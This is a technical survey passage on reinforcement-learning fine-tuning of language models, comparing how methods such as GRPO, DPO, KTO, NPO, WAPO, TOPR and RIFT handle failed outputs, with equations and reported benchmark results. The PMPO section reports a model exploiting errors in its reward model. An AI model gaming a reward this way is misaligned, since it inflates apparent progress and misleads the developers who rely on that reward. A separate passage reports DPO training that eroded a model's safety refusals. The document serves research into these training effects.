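In *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated that when a policy chooses among a fixed set of options, as a language model does with tokens, each training step of size $\eta$ against a rare stored failure lowers its log-odds by between $\eta$ and $2\eta$. Its probability therefore falls exponentially with repeated steps. If a failure starts at 1%, a hundred steps of size 0.1 divide its odds by between 22,000 and 485 million. Most of those steps achieve almost nothing useful, because the model has already stopped producing the failure in practice, but each one still raises the logits of the most likely alternatives.

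Stored successes pull in the opposite direction, so Huo and colleagues also asked where the two forces balance. Let $\rho$ be the total weight on failures divided by the total weight on successes, and let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the weighted averages of the successes and failures in suitable coordinates. If $\rho<1$, the policy settles at

$$m^\star = m_+ + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(m_+-m_-)$$

If a robot is choosing how hard to push a puck, and its successes average 1 and its failures average 0, training on successes alone settles the policy at 1. Training on failures too settles it at 2 with $\rho=0.5$ and at 10 with $\rho=0.9$. If $\rho$ is 1 or more, the policy has no stable resting point. Pushing failures down moderately can therefore move the policy past anything in the data, which may be an improvement, but pushing them down slightly harder can move it to absurd values. For a language model,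 the limit on $\rho$ can be lower than 1, because the formula may call for probabilities below 0 or above 1.

The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so GRPO has $\rho=1$. In the egg group, the one success has an advantage of +1.73 and the three failures have −0.58 each. Repeated training on that group with no other restraint would never settle, but in practice new samples and clipping interrupt the process. Shi and colleagues change the ratio by giving the best outputs in a group an advantage of 3 and leaving the failures' advantages unchanged, which would lower $\rho$ in the egg group to 0.58. They report relative improvements of 5% to 52% over other methods, but their method also repairs failed attempts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reweighting.

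### Losses that weaken the push

PPO and GRPO multiply each token's update by the ratio of its current probability $\pi$ to its probability when sampled, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) shows that the downward push on the logit of a token from a failed attempt is then proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)/\pi_{\text{old}}$. For a token sampled at a probability of 0.9, the push starts at 0.1 and grows to 0.22 as the probability falls to 0.72, where a standard clipping range of 0.2 ends it. Without clipping, the push would peak at a probability of 0.5 and then fade as the probability fell further. The paper identifies large gradients from failures as a main source of PPO's instability.

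Other methods build the restraint into the loss. They measure how far an output has moved from the frozen reference model by its log-ratio:

$$s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The log-ratio starts at zero and becomes negative as the output loses probability. Write $s^+$ for a success and $s^-$ for a failure. In this notation, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s^+-s^-)\big)$$

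KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), does not need pairs. It trains on single outputs labelled good or bad:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_+\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-s^+)\big) & \text{for a success}\\ \lambda_-\,\sigma\big(\beta(s^--z_0)\big) & \text{for a failure}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ set the weight of each label, and $z_0$ is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which training treats as a constant.

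Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, uses only bad outputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues developed it in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) to make models forget unwanted training data. It keeps the failure's half of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta s^-}\big)$$

All these losses have a lower bound of zero. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on $\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$ as the failure loses probability, relative to its initial push, for $\beta=0.1$ and $z_0=0$.

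| Failure's log-ratio | Plain push-down | NPO, or DPO if the success is unchanged | DPO if the success has fallen equally | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.79 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 |

A 500-token output reaches a log-ratio of −50 if its tokens lose only 0.1 nats of log-probability each on average. By then, NPO and KTO have almost stopped pushing the failure down. DPO has stopped only if the gap between the log-ratios of the success and the failure has widened. If both have fallen by the same amount, DPO keeps pushing the failure down at full strength, however rare it is.

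KTO's push also weakens when a failure has become much more likely than it was under the reference model, so KTO can be slow to correct the mistakes that training has reinforced most. NPO, by contrast, pushes hardest on those outputs.

Huo and colleagues propose a method called DRPO that leaves the push unchanged while the failure is reasonably likely and weakens it beyond a threshold. For a single choice among tokens, the weight is

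$$\omega=\min\{1,(\pi/\pi_\tau)^{a}\}$$

where $\pi_\tau$ is the threshold probability and $a$ sets how quickly the weight falls. With a threshold of 0.01 and $a=1$, a failure at 0.0001 gets a hundredth of the full weight. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* uses a similar weight based on the probability ratio. Huo and colleagues prove that under DRPO a failure's probability falls only as a power of the number of steps, instead of exponentially. NPO's weight has the same mathematical form when the failure is rare, so it slows the decline in a similar way but does not end it.

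### When the preferred output loses probability too

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the success becomes less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the success drops by 5 nats and that of the failure by 20. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, but the success is now less than 1% as likely as before. Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. The probability taken from both outputs goes to texts that appear nowhere in the data, and the loss does not control which ones.

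In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin and colleagues studied where probability goes when training makes a response less likely. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply increased the probability of "Yes".

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose one number $h$ inside the model measures how negative the answer should be, and the logits are $2h$ for "Never", $h$ for "No" and $-h$ for "Yes". At $h=1$, the probabilities are 0.71 for "Never", 0.26 for "No" and 0.04 for "Yes". Training can make "No" more likely relative to "Never" only by reducing $h$. At $h=-1$, "No" is 2.7 times as likely as "Never", which matches the preference in the training data, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.11 for "No" and 0.04 for "Never". An update that separates two outputs can change the model's other behaviour more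 when its internal representations of those outputs are more similar.

The same thing can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because the training shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The model is old, but newer models may be affected too, because the problem comes from the loss and the similarity of the paired outputs.

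YSS and colleagues cite two other findings of the same kind. Ren and Sutherland found in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025) that negative updates in DPO-style training on stored data made preferred responses less likely, as well as penalised ones, and left a sharply peaked distribution. They call this the squeezing effect, and pushing down 94 in the earlier table is a small example. Deng, Li and colleagues found in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) that failed trajectories with low likelihood can also cause displacement and collapse under GRPO.

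Results from Huo and colleagues suggest how damaging displacement can be when training keeps reusing the same data. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. All methods used the same fixed set of correct solutions and failures. After 800 to 1,200 steps, only 66% of the DPO model's answers were valid arithmetic expressions, compared with 99% for DRPO. Its pass@8 was 8.5%, compared with 15.7% for DRPO, even though DPO started from a model that already had some supervised training on the task. Huo and colleagues did not measure where the probability went, but a third of the DPO model's outputs were no longer valid expressions, as the task's correct solutions always are.

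### Collapse from old failures

Generating new outputs is slow, so developers want to train on each batch for as long as possible. Standard GRPO typically makes about 4 updates before sampling again. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) increased this to 1,024 to test how long they could train on each batch.

Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was stable but levelled off early with the usual clipping range, which stops updates once a token's probability ratio leaves the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping removed more and more of the data as the policy moved away from the model that had produced it. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning, so the old data was still useful, but the run later collapsed. Before the collapse, the average ratio on tokens from failed outputs dropped sharply, which means the model had pushed these tokens far below their original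 probability.

Tian and colleagues then looked for the updates that caused the collapse. In failed outputs, they marked every token whose probability had fallen below one ten-thousandth of its original value. Removing only these tokens from training did not prevent the collapse, but keeping them and removing the unmarked tokens after the first marked one did.

Output B in the egg problem shows why later tokens might matter. The model wrote "7 × 12 = 74, 74 − 50 = 24". Suppose training has made 74 extremely unlikely after "7 × 12 =". GRPO's ratio for that token is then tiny, so the token's own update has almost no effect. But "74 − 50 = 24" is correct subtraction, and the model still gives it a high probability once the text contains 74. Its tokens have ratios near 1, so GRPO keeps pushing them down at nearly full strength. This makes the model worse at subtraction in a context it no longer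 produces, and because contexts share parameters, it can also make the model worse in contexts it still produces.

An exact correction would multiply together the ratios of all preceding tokens, which would make the weight on everything after 74 tiny. Token-level clipping leaves this product out. Tian and colleagues' method, μ-GRPO, uses a simpler remedy, which is to ignore a whole failed output if any of its tokens falls below the ten-thousandth threshold and use the wide clipping range for everything else. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with total training time in brackets.

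| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% (23.7 h) | 41.8% (17.9 h) | 48.0% (18.1 h) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 66.1% (61.9 h) | 60.2% (54.5 h) | 68.6% (51.3 h) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3% (58.2 h) | 41.2% (23.6 h) | 48.2% (25.9 h) |

μ-GRPO matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of the five models tested, and training took about two-thirds as long on average. Qwen3-8B was the exception, losing two points of accuracy in return for more than halving the time. Each figure comes from the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks, which flatters all the methods and would hide a collapse late in a run. The masking experiments are stronger evidence about the cause, because they changed only which tokens took part in training. They cover a single model, however.

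According to Shi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2, a large production system, uses a similar filter to leave out failed outputs that are far from the current policy.

Huo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In a small artificial task with continuous actions, they removed either the failures close to the current policy or those far from it. Removing the close ones had little effect on the collapse, while removing or capping the distant ones prevented it. Reducing the weight of all failures also prevented the collapse, so the overall size of the push mattered too. In this task, the push from a failure grows with distance, whereas for tokens it just doesn't weaken, so the result may overstate the danger for language models.

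They also varied the total weight on failures. Some weight gave better results than training on successes alone, but too much caused collapse. They had built the task so that the best action lay beyond the successes, in the direction away from the failures, so a moderate weight on failures was bound to help. On Countdown, which had no such guarantee, DRPO reached a pass@8 of 15.7%, compared with 14.0% for training on successes alone. Each figure is the best result from a search over settings with two random seeds, so the 1.7-point difference is weak evidence that training on failures helped.

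### Removing the push altogether

If controlling failures is difficult, a developer can leave them out and keep the rest of the reinforcement learning machinery. YSS and colleagues do this in Winner Advantage Policy Optimization, or WAPO. It calculates advantages within each group as GRPO does, then replaces every negative advantage with zero:

$$A_i^+=\max(A_i,0)$$

In WAPO, failures still affect the group's average reward, but the update never pushes them down. With a pass/fail reward and fresh samples, WAPO amounts to filtered imitation with a weight of about $1-p$ on each success, as in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*. With graded rewards, it trains on every output that scores above its group's average.

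The experiments compared WAPO with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a variant that clips whole outputs instead of single tokens. The models were Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma3-4B, each trained for up to 600 steps on two mathematics datasets and two datasets of questions that require several searches. WAPO stayed stable in every run. DAPO collapsed in several, and GRPO collapsed with Gemma on one of the mathematics datasets.

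WAPO's gains were mostly on the search tasks. On OTT-QA, the hardest dataset, it beat the best stable alternative by 9.9% with Qwen and 3.2% with Gemma. On HotpotQA, the margins were 4.5% and 10.6%. On mathematics, WAPO roughly matched the other methods and learned more slowly at first.

Results on new datasets were split in the same way. Qwen trained with WAPO on HotpotQA scored 34.2% on 2-wiki, a similar set of questions, compared with 29.7% for the next best method. But after mathematics training, Qwen with WAPO scored at most 38.4% on the AIME 2025 competition problems, while GRPO scored 45.1%. Dropping the failures could reduce accuracy where ordinary GRPO was stable.

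The baselines also used unusually loose clipping on failures. For GRPO, the researchers set the clipping parameter to $\epsilon=9$, which puts the lower limit on the probability ratio at −8. The ratio can't be negative, so clipping never stopped a push on a failure. In DAPO, clipping stopped the push only after a token had lost 90% of its probability. YSS and colleagues report that these settings performed best, and that tighter limits on failures did not prevent collapse in some DAPO runs. Still, the comparison is between no push and a push with little or no clipping, and it does not include a filter like the one in μ-GRPO.

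WAPO also outperformed RAFT++, which likewise trains only on successes. RAFT++ gave every successful output the same total weight, so each token in a short output counted for more, and late in training the model often produced little besides the final answer. WAPO divides the loss by a fixed maximum length, which removes this advantage for short outputs. Training only on successes can therefore still be unstable if the loss favours some of them for a reason unrelated to their quality, such as length.

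### Collapse with fresh samples, and from successes

Training can collapse even on fresh samples, so stale failures are not the whole problem. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown using GRPO, with just one update per batch. The policy improved, then moved far from the starting model and collapsed within 800 steps. A small penalty on KL divergence from the starting model did not prevent the collapse. In this setup, the old and new probabilities are equal at the time of the update, so the importance ratio is always 1 and clipping never acts. Clipping did act when they made two updates per batch, and training was stable.

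The researchers trace the problem to outputs that the model already considers very likely. They show that changing an outcome's probability from $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ requires a KL divergence of at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

The same small change in $p$ causes 25 times as much divergence at $p=0.99$ as at $p=0.5$. The gradient is smaller at $p=0.99$, which would normally offset this, but the Adam optimiser rescales gradients, so small ones can still cause sizeable updates. The LGPO method skips any output whose tokens have an average probability above about 0.86. This kept training stable with one update per batch. Skipping the same share of outputs at random made training collapse within 100 steps.

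There is only indirect evidence that likely successes cause collapse by making the model overconfident. Training still collapsed when the researchers skipped only the likely successes, and they did not test skipping only the likely failures. LGPO also skips far more tokens from failed outputs (11.1% of all training tokens) than from successful ones (1.5%). Another 12.1% came from groups with equal rewards and would have had no effect. The experiment shows that likely failures can be harmful even when they are fresh, but not how much likely successes contribute to the collapse.

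Fresh sampling does not protect against this. As a wrong solution to the egg problem becomes rare, the model samples it less often, so GRPO pushes it down less often. But its correct steps also appear in right answers and in other wrong ones. Output D's calculation of 7 × 12 = 84 stays common, and GRPO pushes it down every time it appears in a failed output. GRPO also pushes it up when it appears in a right answer, so the two effects can cancel, but only on average and only if the samples are representative.

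YSS and colleagues give more direct evidence that successes can cause collapse. When they trained SmolLM3-3B only on unlikely tokens from successful outputs, entropy rose and the reward collapsed. Training only on the likely tokens from successes was stable but soon stopped improving the model. Training on both was stable and performed about as well as DAPO. In the three-token example, raising the probability of the unlikely token 84 also raised entropy, from 0.80 to 0.95 nats, because it took probability from the most likely token. Training on the likely tokens in the same successes normally counteracts this.

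The size of each update also matters. Zhang, Kim and colleagues removed clipping from GRPO while keeping two updates per batch, and training became unstable. They then removed it from Dr. GRPO, a variant that makes smaller updates because it does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO was still training on failures, but its reward after 300 steps was nearly the same without clipping (0.73) as with it (0.74).

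## Which approach gets more from the same samples?

Training on failures can be stable and still teach the model nothing beyond what it would have learned by imitating only the successes among the same outputs. A fair test gives both methods the same prompts and the same number of samples, and tunes both with equal care, but few studies do all of this. The result should also depend on the age of the samples, because failures barely change the average update on fresh samples but can change it greatly on stored ones.

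### Fresh samples in every round

Xiong and colleagues ran the most careful test with fresh samples. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on NuminaMath, about 860,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In each iteration, the model generated 4 outputs for each of 1,024 prompts. The team tuned each method's learning rate and batch sizes for its best result. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

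| Method | What it trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Successes | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Successes, with ratio correction and clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairs of a success and a failure | 48.8 | – |
| PPO | Both | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | Both, with rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Both, relative to the group's mean | 56.3 | 28.4 |
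| Reinforce-Rej | As Reinforce, without all-right and all-wrong prompts | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ trains only on successes, while GRPO also uses failures. Both methods drew the same number of samples per iteration, and GRPO's final accuracy was 0.2 points higher on Qwen and 0.8 points higher on Llama. On Qwen, RAFT++ was ahead on one of the three benchmarks and behind on the other two. The failures therefore added very little to final accuracy.

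GRPO leads plain RAFT by 4.0 points on Qwen, but RAFT++, which adds a ratio correction and clipping and still trains only on successes, closes 3.8 points of that gap. It needs both additions, because the ratio correction without clipping did worse than plain RAFT. Using plain filtered imitation as the baseline can therefore make an improvement that comes from better handling of slightly old data look like a benefit of training on failures.

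The methods that use failures differ more from each other than the best of them differs from RAFT++. On Qwen, PPO scored 3.6 points below RAFT++, and iterative DPO scored 7.3 points below it.

### An early lead and a plateau

RAFT++, which trains only on successes, learned faster at first than GRPO, which also trains on failures. RAFT++ slowed noticeably after about 100 iterations, or about 410,000 sampled outputs, and eventually fell behind. A developer with far fewer samples than that would have done better with RAFT++.

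Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of entropy. On both models, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. Imitating successes makes a model more likely to repeat solutions it has already found, which raises accuracy quickly but leaves it few new solutions to learn from. Under GRPO, training against failures kept the outputs more varied.

If lost variety causes the plateau, other ways of preserving variety should help too. Xiong and colleagues tried one on Llama, raising the upper clipping limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. This let unlikely tokens in successful outputs gain more probability before clipping stopped them. Entropy became steadier, and this version of RAFT++ earned more reward late in training than the original. This suggests that at least part of the benefit of training on failures can be obtained without them. However, the evidence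 is a training curve for one model, and it doesn't show whether the change would have closed the 0.8-point gap to GRPO.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a higher cost to leaving out the failures. They trained three Qwen-based models on successes only, on failures only, and on both using DAPO:

- With Qwen2.5-7B-Math, either half of the data improved the model, but less than both together.
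- With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs, either half alone made it worse.
- With Qwen3-8B-Base, training on successes made the reward drop sharply and then recover, as the model learned to guess answers without working them out. Training on failures made the reward fluctuate and eventually produced garbled text.

The guessing resembles what RAFT++ did late in the WAPO experiments, where the loss favoured short outputs, so it may be due more to how the loss treats length than to leaving out failures. DAPO also normally samples extra prompts, so runs with the same number of training steps may have used different numbers of samples. The results are mostly given as plots, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are.

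Tang and colleagues also scaled the advantages of successes or failures by factors from 0.2 to 5. Doubling the weight on successes had about the same effect as halving the weight on failures, so the ratio of the two weights mattered more than their absolute size. More weight on successes raised the training reward faster but made outputs shorter and less varied. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, the only model in this test, validation results were best when successes had half the weight of failures.

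Tang and colleagues counted short word sequences in the model's outputs to study what it was learning. Training on successes reused the most sequences from earlier correct outputs. Training on failures produced the most sequences that had never appeared before, and DAPO fell in between on both measures. They call the number of new sequences "discovery", but garbled text would also score highly on it.

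### An earlier test with a reward model

The same three-way comparison appeared a year earlier, outside mathematics. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* cites a 2024 paper by Tajwar and colleagues, which recommended training on suboptimal on-policy data, among the works that made the case for negative examples. In the same year, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, introduced PMPO, which has a separate term for each kind of output:

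$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\in\text{accepted}}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\in\text{rejected}}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Training maximises this expression. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, training is filtered imitation. With $\alpha=0$, it only lowers the probability of failed outputs, and with $\alpha=0.5$ it does both. The last term keeps the policy close to a reference model.

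Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested all three settings on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using 500,000 prompts from real conversations. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The two highest-ranked answers counted as accepted and the other two as rejected, so every prompt supplied both kinds, even when all four answers were good or all four were bad.

Training on both successes and failures raised the reward fastest, but it also exploited errors in the reward model fastest. Partway through training, the model's answers began to do worse when GPT-4 compared them with the original Gemma's. A method that learns more from each sample also learns more from scoring errors, and the resulting rise in reward will look like progress if a comparison reports only the training reward.

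Lowering the probability of answers without imitating any worked only with a strong enough KL term. The researchers used $\beta=2$ for this setting and $\beta=0.5$ when they combined it with imitation, while imitation alone needed no KL term. The settings therefore differed in their KL terms as well as in which outputs they used.

The gap was much larger in the same paper's robot-stacking experiment, which used stored data. Imitating all the recorded behaviour with extra weight on the good actions earned a reward of 26. Imitating it all while making the bad actions less likely earned 77, and combining both changes earned 93. The researchers had arranged the data so that the labelled part contained few good examples, and they say the effect may be weaker in more natural settings.

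### Prompts with only wrong answers

Reinforce did worse than RAFT++ in both of Xiong and colleagues' tests, by 2.2 points on Qwen and 3.4 on Llama, although it used all the data. To find out why, they trained several variants on Llama. Dropping prompts whose four answers were all wrong raised the training reward more than any other single change. Dropping prompts whose four answers were all right did not help much. Reinforce-Rej, which drops both kinds, gave slightly higher reward and steadier entropy. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, added little.

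When all four answers to a prompt are wrong, Reinforce gives each a reward of −1, so the update pushes all four down and raises none. With endless fresh samples this would do no harm on average, because rewards of +1 and −1 are equivalent, up to a factor of two, to rewards of 1 and 0 with a fixed baseline of 0.5. But 0.5 is a poor baseline for a hard prompt. In the earlier calculation with very many possible outputs and a pass rate of 0.1, it gives a variance of $0.25\,G^2$, compared with $0.09\,G^2$ when the baseline equals the pass rate. At that pass rate, about two-thirds of groups of four would be all wrong, so these groups account for much of the noise.

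Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms Reinforce mainly because it ignores all-wrong prompts, but one of their variants does not fit this explanation. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward also gives an all-wrong prompt an advantage of zero, yet this variant did not earn more reward than Reinforce and moved further from the starting model. The difference must lie partly in how the variants treat mixed groups. On the egg problem, with one success and three failures, Reinforce-Rej gives the failures three times as much total weight as the success, while subtracting the mean gives the success and the failures equal total weight. Xiong and colleagues tested the variants on one model, without repeated runs, so the results show that all-wrong prompts can do harm but not how much of GRPO's lead comes from ignoring them.

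### Many steps on stored samples

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes a method, TOPR, for training on a dataset that the policy has moved away from. Let $\mu$ be the model that produced the data. The method works as follows:

1. Sample several outputs per prompt from $\mu$, and give each success a reward of +1 and each failure −1.
2. Give every success a weight of 1, as in filtered imitation.
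3. Give every failure a weight of $\min(\pi(y)/\mu(y),\,1)$, so that the push fades as the failure becomes less likely.
4. Update the policy, recalculate the failures' weights and repeat.

A failure whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value gets a weight of 0.1, while one whose probability has tripled stays at a weight of 1. The ratio uses the probability of the whole output, so the log-probabilities of its tokens need to fall by only 2.3 nats in total for the weight to reach 0.1.

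TOPR does not reduce the weight of successes in this way. Suppose training has accidentally made a correct solution ten times less likely. An exact ratio correction would give that solution a weight of 0.1, so the model would be slow to recover it, while TOPR still trains the model to imitate it at full weight. In the experiments, keeping successes at full weight mattered when they carried only a small share of the total weight. When they carried a large share, applying the capped ratio to them as well gave practically the same results.

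The baseline then sets the mix. Subtracting a baseline $c$ from the rewards gives successes a weight of $1-c$ and failures a weight of $1+c$, before the reduction in step 3. If a share $p$ of the dataset consists of successes, their share of the total weight becomes

$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1+c)}$$

In a dataset that is half successes and half failures, $c=0.6$ gives successes a weight of 0.4 and failures a weight of 1.6, so successes make up 20% of the total weight. With $c=-1$, failures have no weight, and the method becomes filtered imitation.

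The researchers varied this share using Llama 3 8B and two datasets of 50,000 answers to GSM8K problems, one with 10% successes and the other with 50%. With both datasets, test accuracy was highest at an effective share of about 10–20% and fell markedly above 50%. The best range was similar on MATH. These results count against the usual advice to set the baseline at the average reward, because under that advice the best share would depend on how many successes the dataset contains.

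At TOPR's 10–20% share of successes, failures carry four to nine times as much weight as successes. When failures outweigh successes, training on stored data has no stable resting point unless the weight on failures fades, as it does in TOPR. The best mix therefore depends on how a method limits the push away from failures, and TOPR's 10–20% doesn't apply to a method without such a limit. Tang and colleagues' preferred ratio, with fresh samples and clipping, corresponds to an effective success share of about a third.

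To measure what the failures contributed, the researchers removed them from the main GSM8K dataset, which had 16 samples for each of 7,473 questions. Training on the remaining successes was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy, though the paper shows this only in a plot. Most of the benefit of including failures came from questions that the model rarely or never answered correctly. Both runs drew on the same samples, but the successes-only run may have had fewer updates, because about a third of the samples were failures and removing them shortens each pass by that much. TOPR also learned faster over several rounds of sampling with 50,000 training examples per round, so the number of examples probably does not explain the whole difference.

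A further experiment discarded most of the successes instead. For each problem, the researchers sampled 64 answers, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with randomly chosen failures. This reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% when they chose from all the answers at random. Both runs used TOPR, so the 4.2-point difference reflects the mix of successes and failures, not the gain over filtered imitation. Discarding successes helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were scarcer.

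### Replacing the loss on failures

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, also train on stored samples, but change the loss instead of using a probability ratio. The simplest way to include failures is to multiply the likelihood loss by the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}}=-r\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

For a failure with $r=-0.2$, this loss equals $0.2\log\pi_\theta$, which is −0.9 when the failure has a probability of 0.01 and −2.8 when it has a probability of one in a million. The loss has no minimum, so training can always reduce it further by making the failure rarer. Liu and colleagues call this problem an exploding gradient, because the derivative with respect to the probability is $-r/\pi_\theta$. However, the gradient on the failure's logit never exceeds 0.2. The problem is that this gradient does not shrink as the failure becomes rarer, which is true of any plain push-down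 update on stored data.

RIFT (reward-informed fine-tuning) keeps the logarithm for successes and removes it for failures:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIFT}}=\begin{cases}-r\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{for a success } (r=1)\\ -r\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{for a failure } (r=-0.2)\end{cases}$$

A failure's loss now lies between 0 and 0.2, and when the failure's probability is small, the gradient on its logit shrinks in proportion to that probability. RIFT needs no reference model, so it used about 20 GB of memory for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 43 GB for DPO.

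The formula leaves it unclear whether failures affect training. A 200-token output whose tokens have an average probability of 0.8 has a total probability of roughly $4\times10^{-20}$. If the loss used this total probability, failures would have no noticeable effect, and RIFT would amount to filtered imitation. The paper's appendix discusses the penalty token by token, which would avoid the problem.

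Liu and colleagues sampled 8 answers to each of 3,000 MATH problems or 4,000 NuminaMath problems. They then trained for three passes, either on all the answers with RIFT or on only the successes with filtered imitation. RIFT's lead, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, ranged from 1.8 to 11.4 points. The paper gives the smallest lead as 1.4 points, but the averages it reports, 37.7% and 35.9%, differ by 1.8. It also reports a 19.1-point lead in pass@8, but the row for filtered imitation is identical to another model's row of average accuracies, probably because of a copying error.

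Filtered imitation also used different software and a learning rate five times as high as RIFT's. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, it lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 37.9%, while RIFT raised it to 44.0%. Most of that 6.1-point gap comes from the drop under filtered imitation, which too high a learning rate could have caused.

A direct test of whether the failures help would be to set the penalty on them to zero and leave everything else in RIFT unchanged. In their ablation, Liu and colleagues instead tried penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which gave averages of 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2%. They present this as evidence that RIFT is robust to the size of the penalty. One would also expect similar averages if the failures had little effect and the learning rate accounted for much of the gain.

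Part of the improvement may have come from answering in the expected format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 66.4% of its sampled answers right on the MATH training problems, but only 35.6% on the MATH test before training. RIFT raised the test score to 59.6%, still below the pass rate in the sampled data. Familiarity with the training problems could explain some of the gap between the sampled and test scores, but so could a change of prompt or answer format. Filtered imitation reached only 37.2% on the same test, a surprisingly small gain from nearly 16,000 correct answers.

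Within each training set, RIFT's lead over filtered imitation was larger when more problems had both right and wrong answers. On MATH, the lead was 11.4 points when 85% of problems had both and 1.9 points when 32% did. On NuminaMath, however, it was only 3.9 points when 87% did. Each figure comes from a different combination of model and dataset, so the share of problems with both may not explain the differences in RIFT's lead.

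### Contrasting outputs too weak to imitate

Worse outputs can also be useful when the better ones are not good enough to copy. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of better and worse responses, and removed all responses from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained Llama models either to imitate the better response in each remaining pair or, using DPO, to prefer it to the worse one.

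Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. Training it to imitate the better response in each pair lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 57.8 to 54.0 with imitation and to 59.0 with DPO.

A test that counted bold section headings shows the mechanism more clearly. The 3-billion-parameter model normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the number to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, while pairing answers that both had three headings left it almost unchanged from the original 5.9. DPO moves the model in the direction of the difference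 between the preferred and rejected answers, with no target to stop at. The model can therefore improve on its examples, but it can also go far past any sensible answer.

Training on the difference between two responses can work better than imitating either one, because faults they share may cancel out. Suppose two models both explain too little, but one makes fewer arithmetic errors. Imitating either model teaches the student to explain too little and to make arithmetic errors, while training on the difference mainly teaches better arithmetic. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. They show that a student can, with high probability, improve by learning from the difference between two weaker, misleading teachers if one teacher is better than the other.

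Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also learned from its own answers. Imitating them lowered its average score from 63.9 to 62.7, while using DPO to prefer them to a smaller model's answers raised it from 63.9 to 64.3. The model could already write all the answers it learned to prefer, although the smaller model's rejected answer may have been better on some prompts. In a larger experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model paired with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. On a set of 11 benchmarks, it matched Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers had used much larger models and GPT-4o to produce the preference data.

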